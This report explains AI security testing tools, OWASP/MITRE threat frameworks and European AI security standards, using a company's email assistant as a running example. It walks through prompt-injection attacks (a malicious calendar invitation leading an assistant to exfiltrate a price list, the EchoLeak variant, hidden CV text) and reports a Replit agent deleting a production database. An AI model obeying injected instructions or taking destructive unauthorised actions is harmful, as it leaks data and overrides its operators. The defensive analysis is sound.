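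A compromise isn't enough reason to reject a project. After LiteLLM was compromised, its developers checked the previous 20 versions, had an outside firm repeat the review, and found no sign of tampering. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) includes hashes of the audited releases and announces a clean version, 1.83.0, from the rebuilt release process. A public account like this is better evidence of how developers handle a crisis than a good score for having a security policy.

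### Applying OWASP's vendor criteria to garak

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* came out in February 2026 and covers testing services and automated tools. It describes good and bad signs in a vendor's offer and has separate criteria for simple systems, such as chatbots, and advanced ones, such as agents that call tools. It also covers realistic threat models, rigorous evaluation, tool quality, and governance.

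The main purpose is to help buyers recognise superficial testing. Many can't tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*.

The company can turn OWASP's areas into questions about garak as a test of its email assistant.

| Area | Question | Answer for garak 0.18.0 |
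|---|---|---|
| System type | Can it test an agent with tools? | Partly. It connects to whole applications and has probes for agents, but it mostly judges replies, not actions. |
| Range of attacks | Does it go beyond jailbreaks? | Yes. It also tests for prompt injection, data leaks and replies that could attack other software. |
| Threat model | Do the attacks fit this assistant? | Not by default. A standard scan runs every active probe, whatever the application does. |
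| Evaluation | Can someone check the verdicts? | Yes. The report contains every prompt and reply, although some evaluators have no published accuracy grade. |
| Tool quality | Can staff run, repeat and trust it? | Mostly. It has a user guide, a technical reference and regular releases, but no provenance record. |
| Governance | Does it leave useful records, and who is responsible for mistakes? | Partly. It can group results by OWASP risk, but the company has no contract with Nvidia. |

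Garak is therefore a reasonable choice for repeated tests against known attacks, but it shouldn't be the only test of this assistant. An engineer would need to choose relevant probes, plant malicious emails and check whether the assistant sent anything it shouldn't have. Nvidia says on garak's website that its developers respond to reported problems. That helps, but the company running the assistant can't demand a fix by a certain date.

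A company that uses garak needs its own staff to supply the threat model and interpret the replies, which the vendor would do with a paid service. If the staff run only a standard scan and read only the final scores, they will end up with much the same superficial test that OWASP warns buyers about, even though garak can do more.

### Whether anyone inspects the code

Supporters of open-source security tools argue that users can inspect and adapt the code. Erez and colleagues, for example, could replace garak's evaluators and measure the difference because they had access to the code. A company can also correct a faulty rule itself instead of waiting for a vendor. Promptfoo's developers state that evaluations run locally and that prompts never leave the user's machine. An engineer can check that claim by looking at which servers the code contacts, and would find that prompts do go to the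 model's provider when the company tests a rented model.

Few companies have time to read all of a tool's code. PyRIT's installable package is 18.8 megabytes, though not all of that is code, and its dependencies add more. DepScope lists 28 dependencies for LLM Guard, some of which only its developers need. PyPI warns that it doesn't audit the packages it distributes. A company that reads the code on GitHub can still miss an attack, because the package on PyPI may be different.

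The LiteLLM attack supports both sides. Outsiders noticed the malicious versions and reported them the same day, which limited the damage, but anyone whose systems installed new releases automatically could have had their passwords stolen by then.

Open code is still an advantage, because a company usually can't inspect or repair a closed tool it buys. The advantage is small if nobody at the company reads or changes the code. For garak, an engineer could read the evaluators for the attacks that matter most and check where the tool sends data, which is far less work than reading all the code. The company should also pin the exact version of every dependency and wait about a week before installing routine updates, a delay that would have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM. Urgent security fixes are an exception, but an engineer should review them before installing them.

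## Frameworks that list threats and controls

Garak can group its results by OWASP risk, but somebody first has to decide which risks matter for the company's email assistant. Frameworks help with that decision. The main ones are of four kinds:

- A catalogue of attacker techniques describes what attackers do at each step. MITRE ATLAS is the best known.
- A ranked risk list puts the most pressing problems first. OWASP publishes one for language-model applications and another for agents.
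- A risk map links each risk to a part of the system and to whoever can reduce it. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) includes one, and CoSAI maintains an open version.
- A control catalogue lists safeguards that an organisation can put in place and an auditor can check. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is an example.

### Techniques, maps and controls

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's aims, such as getting into a system or taking data out. Some techniques have sub-techniques, such as indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) under prompt injection (AML.T0051). In October 2025, ATLAS had 15 tactics and 66 techniques, and MITRE has added to it since.

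MITRE takes the entries in ATLAS from real attacks and researchers' demonstrations, and its case studies follow an attack from one technique to the next. That makes ATLAS more useful than NIST's taxonomy for planning a test. But MITRE doesn't rank the techniques, so a defender can't learn from ATLAS which one to deal with first.

Google released SAIF in 2023. Its risk map lists 15 risks across an AI system's data, infrastructure, model and application. Google matches each risk with controls and assigns them to the model's creator, to the "model consumer" who builds an application on it, or to both. The company is mainly a consumer, but fine-tuning gives it some of a creator's duties. In October 2025, Google announced that it was donating the map's data to CoSAI, which publishes it as machine-readable files that outsiders can propose changes to.

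The Cloud Security Alliance built AICM by extending its matrix of controls for cloud services. The first version, from July 2025, has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, such as identity and access management. AICM also shows which party is responsible for each control, so it overlaps with the risk maps. The main difference is that an engineer uses a risk map to find safeguards against a particular problem, while an auditor uses AICM to check whether a company has the safeguards it lists.

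Most of these frameworks concentrate on security, but Cisco has a taxonomy that also covers safety. A September 2025 version labels every threat as a privacy, security, safety or relevancy issue. Data poisoning is labeled as security, hate speech as safety, and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as relevancy. A company that filters all of these with one product can use the labels to decide which team handles each alert. Cisco has since published a larger framework that covers both security and safety.

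### OWASP's two lists

OWASP released the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in early August and describes it as the work of hundreds of AI security experts (OWASP, 2026). The project's leaders limit the list to models used as components of an application, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Once a model can call tools and carry memory between sessions, its risks belong in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which first appeared in December 2025.

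The agentic list has ten entries:

| Code | Risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Hidden text gives the agent a new aim |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent does harm with a tool it may use |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acquires more authority than it should have |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool or agent changes its behaviour |
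| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False information in memory steers later tasks |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident false claim persuades a person to approve something harmful |
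| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts independently |

The agentic list is based on expert judgement and known incidents. Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the list, reports in *Agentic Security: Emerging Threats, Mitigations and Challenges* that its reviewers included people from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute, and that Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan took part in a public consultation.

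Both lists include risks other than deliberate attacks. Sotiropoulos's example of a rogue agent is a coding agent at the software company Replit that invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database. Nobody attacked the agent, so this was a safety failure in the narrow sense.

The boundary between the lists is also less clear than OWASP's description suggests. Excessive agency, where a model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, ranks third on the list for models that are only components. The email assistant reads mail, searches a database and sends messages, so the company needs both lists.

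### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Earlier editions depended on practitioners' votes. For 2026, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automated classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incident data for 25%. The project's leaders kept the data's share small so that one unusual year of incidents couldn't outweigh practitioners' votes.

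A simple calculation gives a feel for these weights. Suppose OWASP had averaged each risk's place in the vote and its place in the data:

Combined place = 0.75 × place in the vote + 0.25 × place in the data

Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. If those ranks were ninth and second, the combined figure would be 7.25, which is consistent with its final rank of seventh.

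The same sum doesn't explain prompt injection's rank. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that prompt injection came first in the vote, but that the incident data alone would have left it out of the top ten. Even eleventh place in the data, the highest it could have placed, would give it a score of 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, on which the vote and the data agreed, would score 2 if it came second in both, and would take first place. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than rankings alone, such as scores that reflect how far ahead a risk was, or adjusted the result for prompt injection. The choice of method may have decided which risk came first.

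### What changed from 2025

The same ten subjects remain, but eight of them moved.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | Main change in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Adds instructions hidden in images, audio or video |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | No major change |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Refers readers to the agentic list for models that act independently |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Includes misplaced trust in models and other files |
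| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Adds attacks through fine-tuning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Puts more weight on running up the victim's costs |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Covers wrong answers that lead to wrong actions |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Replaces "system prompt leakage" and adds tool descriptions and retrieved policies |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the index an application searches for relevant text) | 8 | None |
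| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Adds terminal control codes and links that load automatically |

Unbounded consumption rose furthest. A single request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including long reasoning and calls to paid services. Limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, so OWASP also recommends spending caps and automatic cut-offs.

Improper output handling fell furthest, to tenth place, although its scope grew. Its lower place means only that other risks ranked higher based on votes and incident records together. If the assistant writes commands that another program runs, those commands still need to be checked.

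Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, criticized the rise of excessive agency, telling ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system also limits its ability to find and repair its own security flaws. That might matter for an agent that maintains software, but it is a weak reason to let an email assistant send files to strangers, because the assistant doesn't need that permission to repair anything.

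The new order also changes what the codes mean. LLM03, which had already changed meaning in the 2025 list, now stands for excessive agency, so a scan report that uses the code without a year is ambiguous. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language close reading of the list, found that the main page of OWASP's website still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August.

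### What incident records leave out

Incident data is a useful check on opinion, but a failure enters a public database only if somebody notices it and then discloses it. The number of records is therefore:

Records = failures × share noticed × share of those disclosed

Suppose wrong answers and hidden data thefts each happen 1,000 times. If users notice half of the wrong answers but only 5% of the thefts, and companies disclose 10% of the noticed cases, the database will contain 50 wrong answers and 5 thefts. Wrong answers would look ten times as common as thefts, although both happened equally often.

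This bias could partly explain why misinformation ranks high in the data. A customer can often see that a chatbot gave a false answer, whereas a poisoned model may go undetected for years. Many false answers also involve no attacker, so using incident data may have moved a safety problem up a list of security risks. A plain count also ignores severity, so a false answer counts as much as a stolen database.

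Vulnerability databases are also biased, because they record flaws that people report in products, often without evidence that anyone has used them in an attack. A flaw in a popular open-source library is likely to get an entry, while a badly configured assistant inside one company probably won't. Classification adds some uncertainty too, because OWASP left out 1,075 records (14%) for lack of detail and the classifiers may have mislabelled others.

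OWASP attributes the small number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", meaning that organisations work hard to block these attacks, so few successful ones reach public databases. Some evidence supports this. Chen and colleagues found many injections on live websites, but few succeeded in their tests without further refinement.

But the incident counts would be about as low if attacks succeeded and nobody noticed. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models learn to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with Invicti's conclusion that low counts mean the defences are working. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would need data on blocked attempts and on successful attacks that companies found only by searching old logs.

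The vote has its own bias, since many practitioners work for companies that sell protection. Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, advises readers to keep both roles in mind. The ranking is best treated as informed opinion that has been partly checked. A company can use it to check for common problems it has overlooked, but should set its own priorities according to what its assistant can access.

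### One calendar entry in five frameworks

Suppose the company also connects the assistant to its calendar and shared files. An outsider sends an employee a meeting invitation whose description contains an instruction to email the current price list to an outside address. The employee asks the assistant what meetings are scheduled for tomorrow. The assistant reads the invitation, finds the price list and sends it.

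A similar attack has worked on a real product. Sotiropoulos describes a variant of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. In this variant, an email contains hidden instructions to reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments. The victim only has to ask for a summary of the thread to trigger the attack.

The frameworks sort the calendar attack as follows:

| Framework | Where the attack belongs | Recommended action |
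|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), followed by a technique for taking data out | Add guardrails, limit the agent's tools and have a person approve its actions |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | Prompt injection (LLM01), excessive agency (LLM03) and sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) | Remove unneeded tools and permissions, and require approval for high-risk actions |
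| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | Agent goal hijack (ASI01) and tool misuse (ASI02) | Restrict what each tool may do, approve individual actions and watch for unexpected tool use |
| SAIF and the CoSAI Risk Map | Prompt injection and rogue actions | As the model consumer, limit the agent's permissions and ask the user before it acts |
| AICM | Controls on access and on the transfer of sensitive data | Grant the least access the task needs, and keep evidence for an auditor |

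The frameworks recommend broadly the same actions, but they divide the attack differently. ATLAS describes it as a sequence, which suits a tester who wants to reproduce it. The LLM list splits it across three entries, which a diagram in the document helps to connect. Eric explains that the diagram arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, weaknesses that make an attack worse in the middle ring, and the resulting harm in the centre. In this attack, prompt injection is the way in, excessive agency makes it worse, and the leaked price list is the harm.

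OWASP's general advice is to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model and to limit what happens next. Constantin lists four measures that Wilson recommends, and they would help to different degrees in this case:

- Read-only tools would prevent the leak if the assistant had no other way to send data out.
- Acting under the user's own account would not prevent it, because the employee is allowed to open the price list. EchoLeak, too, worked through the victim's own permissions.
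- A policy check between the model and its tools could block attachments to outside addresses.
- Human approval would help if the employee saw the exact file and recipient before the message went out.

So a company could follow one of the recommendations faithfully and still lose the file. The frameworks are good starting points, but an engineer has to trace the attack through the actual system to see which measure would stop it.

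### Crosswalks between frameworks

A crosswalk is a table that matches entries in one framework with entries in others. It saves work when a company has identified a risk using one framework and a customer or auditor asks about another. The crosswalk in an appendix to the 2026 LLM list links its ten risks to nine other frameworks. The appendix states which version of each framework it uses, so readers can still tell which entries match if those entries are later renumbered.

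OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) is much larger. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, the EU AI Act, and NIST and ISO documents. An earlier version, *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, had 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks. The number of possible vulnerability-framework pairs has therefore grown from 820 to 1,275, and each pair may need several controls.

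With so many pairs, some mistakes are likely. GenAI Security Crosswalk's *Security Policy* asks people to report inaccurate mappings, such as one that cites the wrong article of the EU AI Act, in the same way as other security problems. This is sensible, because a company that trusts an inaccurate mapping could put the wrong safeguard in place.

Cisco's taxonomy links many of its threats to the 2025 OWASP list and to ATLAS, but the quality of these matches varies widely.

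| Cisco's entry | Matched with | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | ATLAS: indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Exact |
| Hate speech | OWASP: prompt injection (LLM01:2025) | Loose |

In the exact match, both entries describe an attacker who plants instructions in material that a model will read, so a defence against one also works against the other. The match between hate speech and prompt injection is loose because hate speech is a kind of output and prompt injection is a method of attack. An attacker can use an injection to make a chatbot abusive, but a chatbot can also produce abuse without any attack, and most injections have nothing to do with hate speech.

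Loose matches between frameworks become more misleading when someone follows several in a row. For example, a reader could follow one match from hate speech to prompt injection, and another from there to OWASP's advice to limit a model's permissions. But removing an assistant's access to files would not stop it from insulting customers. A crosswalk would be safer to use if it marked each match as exact, partial or only related.

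Even an exact match shows only that a safeguard is relevant to a threat, not that it works. An audit can establish whether the company has the safeguard, but only a test can show whether it stops the attack. The earlier crosswalk's web app offers to score a company's "coverage" in 60 seconds, based on the frameworks the user says the company follows. Users can also upload the results of security tools, which are better evidence, although any errors in those tools carry over into the score.

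For the calendar attack, the crosswalk might lead the company to a control on least privilege. The company could have a written policy for this and pass an audit of it while the assistant still had permission to email any file to anyone. An engineer could test for this gap by planting malicious invitations in a test calendar and checking whether any files left the company.

### Whether there are too many frameworks

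Critics can fairly object that these frameworks multiply and repeat one another. Prompt injection appears under one name or another in four of the five rows of the calendar table, usually with similar advice. OWASP alone has two flagship AI security projects, the GenAI Security Project and the AI Exchange, according to its *AI Security Overview*. The GenAI Security Project has also issued a separate guide to data security risks and taken over the Agent Control Standard, a specification for enforcing rules on running agents. OWASP also publishes a mapping between its agentic list and AIUC-1, another organisation's set of requirements for AI agents.

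This overlap causes problems. Every new edition can break references in scan reports and crosswalks, and a small company may spend more time matching codes than fixing its assistant. Similar names can also hide differences in scope. For example, both OWASP lists include supply-chain risk, but the agentic list extends it to tools and other agents that an agent connects to while running.

Supporters answer that different people need different documents. A tester needs a sequence of techniques, a developer needs a short list of common mistakes, and an auditor needs controls to check. Some industries also want their own guidance. FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), written for financial firms, covers familiar subjects such as indirect prompt injection and excessive permissions, and maps threats and weaknesses to controls. Short lists are also in demand. OWASP (2026) counted more than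 10,000 downloads of the new LLM list in its first 48 hours.

The reply is convincing for frameworks of different kinds, because a ranked list of risks can't replace a catalogue of controls. It is weaker for frameworks of the same kind, because a developer gains little from reading three such lists that all begin with prompt injection, unless one covers a system or an industry that the others leave out.

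For the email assistant, the company could start with the two OWASP lists and cross out the risks that don't apply. Its testers could then use ATLAS to plan attacks based on the remaining risks. The CoSAI Risk Map would help when the company negotiates with a supplier over who has to fix what, and AICM would help when a customer asks for evidence of controls. Until either need arises, removing the assistant's permission to email files to outside addresses would be a better use of the company's time.

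## Formal standards from ISO/IEC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC

OWASP's lists and the other frameworks can't fully satisfy a customer who wants the company's email assistant to meet a formal standard, or a regulator who wants proof that an AI system complies with the law. Three documents from standards bodies deal directly with the security of AI systems. ISO/IEC 27090 gives advice, ETSI EN 304 223 sets requirements, and the draft prEN 18282 could eventually help a provider show that a high-risk AI system meets the EU AI Act.

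### Guidance, requirements and harmonised standards

Standards writers use certain verbs in fixed senses. "Shall" marks a requirement, so a company that ignores one can't claim to conform. A company can depart from a recommendation, marked by "should", and still conform. ETSI bans "must" from its documents except in direct citations.

A requirements standard contains "shall" provisions that an assessor can check, while a guidance standard contains only advice, so nobody can pass or fail it. A requirements standard binds a company only if the company chooses to follow it, promises to do so in a contract, or operates where the law makes it compulsory. For example, IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) reports that Australia based its mandatory security rules for smart devices, in force since March 2026, on an earlier ETSI standard.

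A harmonised standard has a special legal status in the EU. EU product laws state what a product has to achieve and leave much of the technical detail to standards bodies. For the AI Act, the main ones are CEN and CENELEC, which work together and whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. The usual route has five steps:

1. The European Commission asks the standards bodies to write a standard for a particular law.
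2. A technical committee writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft in an "enquiry".
4. They hold a final vote, and the standards body publishes the text.
5. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Under the AI Act, systems that follow a cited standard get a presumption of conformity, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. A regulator therefore treats the product as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise, according to Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026). A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its method satisfies the law.

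The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. EN 18286, the first standard that CEN and CENELEC completed for the AI Act, describes a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). A provider that follows EN 18286 can rely on it for the Act's quality management rules, but still has to show separately that a high-risk system resists attacks.

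### What ISO/IEC 27090 offers

ISO and IEC are international standards bodies that publish many computing standards jointly. They began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022 and published it in October 2026. The page *ISO/IEC 27090* on the specialist website ISO27001security outlines the standard's structure.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Clause 5 | How ordinary information security applies to AI |
| Clause 6 | Types of attack on AI systems |
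| Clause 7 | Mitigations, and how they interact with threats and with one another |
| Annex A | Attacks matched with life-cycle stages and with the assets they affect |
| Annex B | AI versions of conventional attacks |
| Annex C | Federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data |

The standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection. Each gets about a page describing the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. An engineer could use the entry on prompt injection to explain the problem to a manager, but it is too short to guide the design of an assistant. The references lead to more detailed work.

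The clause on interactions addresses how a defence against one attack can make another easier, which lists of separate threats tend to miss. For example, storing every prompt helps investigators after a data leak but also gives attackers another collection of private messages to steal.

ISO27001security criticises the standard for concentrating on capable outside attackers and largely disregarding accidents and insiders. A security document can reasonably leave out accidents, but leaving out insiders is harder to defend, because an employee with access to the fine-tuning data could poison it on purpose. The site also cautions that the emphasis on detection may suggest that safeguards can't work against an attack nobody has noticed. Some safeguards clearly can, such as removing the assistant's ability to send data out.

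If the company follows ISO/IEC 27090, it can say it used the standard to identify threats and choose safeguards. It can't call the assistant certified, because the standard contains no requirements for an auditor to check. Following the standard also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A buyer who reads "aligned with ISO/IEC 27090" should ask which threats the company considered and what it did about each one.

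### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves something different

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation manages its AI work. Companies can obtain a certificate for it after an outside auditor checks that they have these processes and that staff follow them.

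The certificate therefore covers the organisation and its processes, so the company could keep it even if the assistant still followed instructions in malicious emails. The two ISO/IEC standards are complementary, because 42001 requires a process for handling risks and 27090 describes risks which that process can address.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a company the AI Act's presumption of conformity either. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft quality management standard, has an annex that maps its contents to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A certified company can probably reuse much of its paperwork, but it would still have to meet whatever EN 18286 adds.

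### The 13 principles of EN 304 223

ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. The standard covers AI models and systems that organisations intend to deploy, including generative AI, and leaves out systems that academics build only for research. It gives most of the duties to three roles:

- Developers create or adapt a model or system.
- System Operators deploy it and keep it running.
- Data Custodians control the data and decide who may use it.

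The company has all three roles because it fine-tuned the model, runs the assistant and controls the customer correspondence. Its employees are End-users, and as System Operator the company has to inform them about matters such as how the assistant will use their data.

The standard's 13 principles contain 72 numbered provisions, of which 49 include at least one "shall".

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With a "shall" | With only a "should" |
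|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4: awareness, secure design, risk management, human responsibility | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10: communication with users | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13: disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 | 0 |

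The requirements are weakest in the maintenance phase. System Operators "shall" log system and user actions but only "should" analyse the logs for attacks and unexpected behaviour, so an operator could conform without analysing them.

Some provisions are easy to check. One begins "Developers shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" and applies to components that other parties receive. An assessor can recompute the hashes. Another requires Developers and System Operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which an assessor can look for on the company's website.

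Other provisions are too vague to test as written. Developers and System Operators have to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". The provision doesn't specify which attacks, or how often the system has to withstand them. Read literally, it would rule out most agents, since Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded on at least 30% of tasks against every agent they tested. An assessor would have to read it as requiring reasonable effort, and assessors will differ on what is reasonable.

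The provision on permissions falls between these. It allows a system access to other systems only "as required for functionality", which an assessor can test once the company has written down what the assistant is for. Permission to send messages breaks the rule if the assistant's job is to summarise mail, but almost any permission passes if the company defines the job as "handling email".

Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible, says the standard means that organisations can have "full confidence" in AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). But the standard itself warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after an organisation applies controls, which fits the evidence on scanners and detectors much better than Cadzow's claim does.

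### From a UK code to a European standard

EN 304 223 grew out of British and American guidance, as techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains. Its history runs as follows:

- In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA issued guidelines for developing AI systems securely.
- In 2024, the UK government consulted internationally on a voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security.
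- In April 2025, ETSI published technical specification TS 104 223, the first version of the present document.
- From September to December 2025, national standards organisations voted on turning it into a European standard.
- By 30 September 2026, those organisations had to adopt it nationally and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

The European text's definition of End-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", a trace of this origin. TechUK expected the UK government to update the code to match the standard.

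IDM notes that the document carries more weight as a European standard than it did as a technical specification. But the vote didn't make it compulsory for companies, and it isn't a harmonised standard for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) identifies that first standard as EN 18286, which was approved six months after EN 304 223.

ETSI has planned several companion documents. TR 104 128 gives examples of how to implement the provisions. TS 104 216 describes how to assess whether an AI system conforms to them, so it could settle what counts as evidence that a system can "withstand" attacks. TechUK reported in January 2026 that TS 104 216 was still in development. Without a common method, two assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same assistant, so a buyer should ask for the evidence behind any claim of conformity. The company should check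 the status of TS 104 216 before it pays for an assessment.

### How prEN 18282 organises threats and measures

CEN and CENELEC began work on the draft standard prEN 18282 in October 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, Germany's national standards body. The draft released for comment in May, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. The draft covers only threats specific to AI, so a provider also needs ordinary cybersecurity.

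A provider that follows the draft first examines the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks. It then chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. The clause on measures covers five classes of threat:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning
- evasion
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting training data or model parameters
- model flaws

For each class, the draft has a section on each of five kinds of measure, which makes a grid of 25 cells. The classes and kinds of measure both come from the wording of Article 15(5). The next table illustrates one row, using the risk that an outsider poisons the company's assistant by sending emails that end up in its fine-tuning data. The examples don't come from the draft.

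| Kind of measure | Example for data poisoning |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Keep emails from unknown senders out of the fine-tuning data |
| Detect | Search the data for groups of suspiciously similar messages |
| Respond | Stop using the affected model |
| Resolve | Remove the messages and fine-tune a clean copy again |
| Control | Limit the assistant's permissions so that a poisoned model does less damage |

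The draft uses "control" narrowly, to mean a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack over time. In most frameworks, including AICM, the word means any safeguard. A company that copies controls between the draft and AICM could therefore misclassify them.

The grid makes it harder to rely on prevention alone. If the company filters its training data but has no plan for a poisoned model, the empty cells will show the gap. The measures apply only "where appropriate", though. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative but must justify the choice in the technical documentation. That flexibility makes sense while many defences remain immature, but regulators will have to judge whether the justifications are adequate.

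### The short clause on generative AI

The draft has about 11 pages on the five threat classes but only about one on generative AI, and that clause isn't divided into the five kinds of measure. This is thin coverage for the technology behind most new assistants, especially since prompt injection is first on OWASP's list. The imbalance is probably due in part to the law, because Article 15(5) lists poisoning and evasion but not prompt injection.

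Other parts of the draft cover some attacks on language models. The draft classifies tampering with the documents a model retrieves as data poisoning and the theft of a system prompt as a confidentiality attack, and it defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately. Even so, it devotes more text to corrupted training data than to malicious emails sent to a company's email assistant.

### What the testing clause adds

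The draft's testing clause has separate sections for resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team tests that combine attacks. It also deals with three matters that EN 304 223 mostly leaves to the company:

- the points in the life cycle at which testing has to happen
- the assumptions testers make about what the attacker knows
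- the criteria for accepting a result

Whether an AI system passes a security test can depend on how much the attacker knows. Two companies could report the same attack success rate after facing attackers of very different strength, so a result means little unless the testers state what they assumed the attacker knew.

### The draft's status and the new deadlines

The German public enquiry on prEN 18282 ran from 15 May to 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC don't appear to have announced the outcome by early December. In June, CEN-CENELEC's entry listed the draft as not harmonised, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. The Commission cites finished standards, so following the draft gives a provider no presumption of conformity.

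Providers do have more time than they expected. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law from July, set new dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

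The amending law gives the late arrival of standards as one reason for the delay. A system put on the market before the rules start to apply to it is generally exempt until its provider significantly changes its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

A high-risk system can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement by meeting the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. This applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the same requirements.

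CEN and CENELEC had tried to avoid the delay. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that their technical boards adopted in October 2025 to make the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft was approved at enquiry, the standards bodies would skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version.

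The planned date for EN 18282 misses that target by less than two weeks. The draft comes from the same Commission request as the others, so the shortcut probably applies to it. If it does, a national body that asked this summer for more coverage of generative AI may have to wait for the second edition.

The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal within about three months of the standard's publication. At the same pace, it would cite EN 18282 around April 2027, roughly eight months before the first deadline. One earlier case is a weak basis for a forecast, and the Commission could take longer over a more technical text.

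### One requirement in three documents

Suppose the company wants to adapt its assistant to rank job applications. An applicant could instruct the model to put them first by hiding white text on a white page of their CV. The company therefore wants to do adversarial testing before release, which means attacking the system to see whether it fails.

Under the AI Act, an assistant that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, but one that only summarises mail probably does not. The company would also be the provider, because it develops the system and puts it into service under its own name.

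| Question | ISO/IEC 27090 | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is testing before release a requirement? | No | Yes | Yes, in a clause of testing requirements |
| Who is responsible? | The company decides | Developers and System Operators | The provider |
| Which attacks? | Offers a list of threats to consider | Doesn't specify | The provider identifies the relevant ones |
| When does a system pass? | No pass or fail | Doesn't specify | Has a section on acceptance criteria |
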